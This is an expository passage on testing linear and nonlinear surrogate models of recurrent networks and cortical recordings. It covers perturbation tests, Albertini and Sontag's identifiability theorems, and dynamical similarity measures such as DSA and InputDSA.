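One of the benchmark's experiments fitted 30 models with 3 to 64 latent variables to recordings of a three-bit flip-flop network. Each model used a small neural network to update its latent variables. Models with three variables missed features of the activity, while the largest ones tended to add features that were not there. Measures that need the ground truth gave results that closely matched those from measures that do not.

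A latent LDS underfitted the flip-flop network, although two nonlinear models reproduced its activity well. The LDS underfitted because linear models obey superposition, so a pulse adds the same amount whatever value is stored. A positive pulse must add 2 to flip a stored −1 to 1, but nothing if the value is already 1. In a linear model that makes this flip, a second positive pulse takes the value from 1 to 3.

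Cycle-consistency can mislead when a surrogate has few outputs, because it tests whether the current outputs alone determine the current latent variables. The minimal model with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 fails this test because it has two state variables and only one output, even though it needs both variables. The observability test also uses later outputs, and the model correctly passes it.

### Decoding from untrained networks

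A successful linear map shows that the network's state contains some information, but not that the network has learned to compute it. Hennig and colleagues compared their networks with an ideal observer, whose beliefs track the probability of each of the task's 25 hidden states. A linear readout of the trained networks accounted for 61% of the variance in beliefs in one version of the task and 67% in the other, compared with 38% and 41% for the same networks before training.

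Random networks do this well because their activity retains traces of recent odours and rewards, which the fitted readout can combine. With suitable random weights and a trained readout, they could predict reward nearly as well as the trained networks. A trained network with only two hidden units also predicted reward accurately, but it encoded beliefs much less completely.

The dynamics distinguished trained from untrained networks better. An ideal observer needs to remember an odour for up to 14 time steps, because the reward may come that late, but can return to its resting belief about 10 steps after a reward. Every trained network likewise took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, while the untrained networks did not. Anyone who reports that a surrogate's variables can be decoded from a network should therefore run the same decoder on an untrained copy, and check that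 the decoded variables change over time as the surrogate predicts.

### Two mechanisms that fit equally well

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' study shows how little a good fit may reveal about mechanism. A cue told the monkeys whether to judge the motion or the colour of the dots and ignore the other. The fitted models had the form

x' = Ax + B_m u_m + B_c u_c,  y = Cx,

where y is the recorded activity, averaged over trials, and u_m and u_c are the motion and colour inputs. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues inferred the inputs from the recordings too. They penalised large inputs so that the recurrent dynamics had to account for as much of the activity as possible.

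In one version, A changed with the cue and the input matrices stayed fixed, so the evidence entered in the same way in both contexts and the recurrent dynamics discarded the irrelevant part. In the other, the input matrices changed and A stayed fixed, so the evidence entered differently in each context. The two versions fitted about equally well, with 16 and 18 latent variables. Letting both A and the input matrices change did not improve the fit, but keeping both fixed made it much worse. The recordings therefore show that something besides the starting state depends on context, but they don't show which part.

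Earlier work on the same recordings had considered changing inputs unlikely because plots of the activity seemed to show stable inputs. However, the version with changing inputs reproduced those plots and needed only modest changes in the inputs. On average, irrelevant motion input was 38% weaker than relevant motion input, and irrelevant colour input was 22% weaker, with some change in direction.

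The ambiguity arises partly because the amount of evidence that enters a mode is ℓᵀBu, where ℓ is the mode's left eigenvector. Changing the dynamics can alter ℓ and so produce the same product as changing the inputs, which alters B. With an artificial network, the researcher can avoid the ambiguity by supplying the true inputs and reading the weights.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues then fitted the same models to a network trained on the task. They knew that this network's inputs were fixed and its dynamics changed with context. Both versions of the model fitted the network's activity equally well, but the incorrect one needed a very large number of latent variables and amplified some disturbances extremely. Fits to the monkeys' activity had no such warning signs, so they could not tell from this comparison which mechanism the cortex uses.

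In the models of cortex, evidence first entered modes that decayed within about 140 to 220 milliseconds, and later appeared in modes that lasted more than 475 milliseconds. Fits to the trained network showed no such sequence, which suggests that the sequence in the cortical models is not just a side effect of approximating a nonlinear network with a linear model.

The number of slow modes was less reliable. The trained network stored its running total on a curved line attractor, yet the linear fits gave it several slow modes. A linear update that holds several states fixed also preserves the differences between them, as in Chung and colleagues' argument about stored values. If the states lie on a straight line, one eigenvalue of 1 is enough, but on a curve the differences point in different directions, so A needs two eigenvalues of 1, and more if the curve bends out of the plane. The number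 of slow modes therefore reflects the dimension of the flat space that contains the curve rather than the number of quantities the network stores. In the trained network, 20–22% of the fitted modes were slow, compared with 35–55% in the cortex of the monkey analysed in most detail. Curvature might therefore account for only some of the slow modes in cortex.

### Matched perturbations

Pushing the state off the curve can expose these extra slow modes, because the network returns to the curve while the surrogate retains the displacement.

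To test the surrogate with a perturbation, we take a hidden state h from an ordinary run, add a change δ, and let the network continue with the same inputs. The effect of the change is the resulting output minus the output of the unperturbed run. We then add Pδ to the surrogate's state, where P is the linear map from the network's state to the surrogate's, and measure the effect in the same way. The surrogate passes if the two effects agree.

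For a linear network with update matrix J, the surrogate passes for every δ if the two readouts agree and PJ = AP. The two-unit network from the discussion of eigenvectors, with J = [[0.9, 0.5], [0, 0.4]] and output h₁ + h₂, meets both conditions. Its one-variable surrogate has A = 0.9 and P = (1, 1). Adding 1 to h₂ changes the output of both models by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ changes neither output. The surrogate cannot recover h₁ and h₂ separately, so it fails the state-faithfulness test, but it correctly predicts how any change to the hidden state affects the output.

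This works because the surrogate leaves out only an unobservable direction. A minimal realisation also leaves out observable directions that no input can reach, and testing on held-out data will not detect that omission. Someone who plans to edit the network's state should therefore keep its whole observable part, even if the surrogate is then not minimal.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues used simulated perturbations to separate their two mechanisms. They pushed the state of each fitted model along principal components of the recorded activity. Several perturbations grew before fading in models whose dynamics depended on context, whereas they decayed without growing first in models whose inputs depended on context. Models with both kinds of change fell in between. The result held across 100 fits of each type, but only when they measured the whole state. Along the direction that encoded the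 monkeys' decision, the average effects were similar, and briefly switching off an input produced only subtle differences.

The network may not obey superposition, so the tester should perturb it at several points in a run and by several amounts. Very large perturbations are hard to interpret because they can drive the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

### Why a linear surrogate cannot identify units

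Even a surrogate that passes every test does not reveal what individual units do, because its coordinates are arbitrary.

Nonlinear networks are different. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form

x' = Dx + σ(Ax + Bu),  y = Cx,

where D is diagonal and σ acts on each unit separately. They assumed that the network starts at x = 0 and meets four conditions:

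- σ is smooth and odd, has a nonzero slope and infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero, and flattens out for large inputs. The tanh function qualifies.
- Every unit feeds directly into at least one output.
- Every unit receives input, and no two units have the same input weights, even after a change of sign.
- The linear system with matrices A + D and B is controllable.

Almost all choices of weights satisfy the last three conditions. If two such networks give the same outputs for every input sequence, they have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from the order and signs of the units. Flipping a unit's sign means reversing the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights, which doesn't change the output because σ is odd. A network with three units therefore has 48 equivalent versions, whereas a linear model has infinitely many.

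The first step of the proof shows where the extra information comes from. After one step from rest, the output is Cσ(Bu). Suppose two tanh units give

y = 2 tanh(u) + tanh(3u).

No other combination of two tanh units has this response, apart from changes of order and sign, so the response determines all the input and output weights. If the units were linear, the response would be 2u + 3u = 5u, and any number of other weights would produce it too. Albertini and Sontag then use large inputs, which saturate σ, to isolate D, and then recover A.

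For very small inputs, the network's response depends only on the Markov parameters C(A + D)ᵏB. The information that identifies individual units is therefore in the nonlinear part of the response, which a linear surrogate leaves out.

A second paper by Albertini and Sontag, *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, covers networks without the term Dx that can start in any state. It replaces the conditions on direct readout and controllability with observability. Observability requires a chain of nonzero weights from every unit to some output, and no nonzero direction in state space that both A and C map to zero. Units without such a chain, like the unread third unit in the linear example, can be deleted without changing the output.

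Both theorems apply to networks without bias terms and require exact agreement on every input. Approximate agreement is much weaker evidence. When Valente, Pillow and Ostojic fitted low-rank networks to recorded activity, the activity matched closely but the weights did not. A claim about a particular unit needs direct evidence from the network, such as the unit's weights or the effect of silencing it.

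### Comparing the dynamics of two systems

Since coordinates are partly arbitrary, several methods compare the dynamics of two systems after aligning them. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Combine each recorded state with a number of earlier ones, which is a form of Koopman lifting.
2. Reduce these longer vectors to r dimensions and fit a linear update matrix to each system.
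3. Rotate or reflect one system to bring the two matrices as close together as possible, and report the distance that remains:

d = min ‖A₁ − QA₂Qᵀ‖,

where the minimum is over orthogonal matrices Q and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks with four architectures on the three-bit flip-flop task. Comparing the shapes of their trajectories grouped the networks by architecture, but DSA put them all close together, which agrees with earlier evidence that they share the same arrangement of fixed points. DSA also separated three noisy systems with different attractors, even though their inputs had been chosen to make their average trajectories indistinguishable. The noise helped because how a system recovers from small random disturbances reveals its dynamics.

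The restriction to rotations and reflections affects the result. The matrices

[[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.9, 4], [0, 0.5]]

have the same eigenvalues, and an invertible change of coordinates turns one into the other. Their DSA distance is nevertheless 3.8, because no rotation removes the transient growth in the second. That is useful when the coordinates represent real activity, since transient growth was what separated Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' two mechanisms. For two surrogates in arbitrary coordinates, it can create a difference where none exists. DSA reduces this problem by rescaling the data to equal variance in every direction before fitting.

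The linear models in DSA are approximations. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the number of earlier states has to be tuned to capture nonlinear dynamics. A raw distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) obtains one by shuffling the time steps of one recording and measuring how much closer the real recordings are than the shuffled ones. For large collections of networks, *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) offers a faster version of DSA.

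The original DSA ignores inputs, so it can score two identical systems as different if they receive different inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) fits both A and B and compares the two systems' controllability matrices (B, AB, A²B, …). After finding the rotation that best aligns them, it reports separate distances for the recurrent dynamics and for the effect of the input.

The tests of InputDSA used simulated systems with 20 state variables, only two of which were recorded. Each system combined one of two recurrent matrices with one of two input matrices. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the original DSA scored 0.60 at grouping systems by their recurrent matrix, and InputDSA scored 0.94. For grouping by input matrix, InputDSA scored 0.83 with subspace identification but only 0.19 with ordinary regression. An input also affects the recorded variables later,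 through the unrecorded ones, and regression does not separate this delayed effect from the direct one.

Huang and colleagues also compared 15 artificial agents trained to find the source of an odour. The five best responded to input in similar ways, while the five worst differed from them and from one another. The recurrent dynamics did not differ significantly between the two groups. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) uses the same two distances to test whether networks with similar wiring have similar dynamics.

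InputDSA assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may misjudge networks in which one input changes the effect of another, as "not" does with "good". It also needs inputs varied enough to excite all the relevant modes. Huang and colleagues suggest combining it with perturbations by applying the same known pulses to a model and the system it represents, then comparing the responses.

The controllability matrix does not include the readout C, so InputDSA gives full weight to activity that never affects the output. Under InputDSA, the network with the unread third unit would count as different from the same network without it. If only the outputs matter, comparing the Markov parameters is simpler, because they do not depend on the coordinates and need no alignment.
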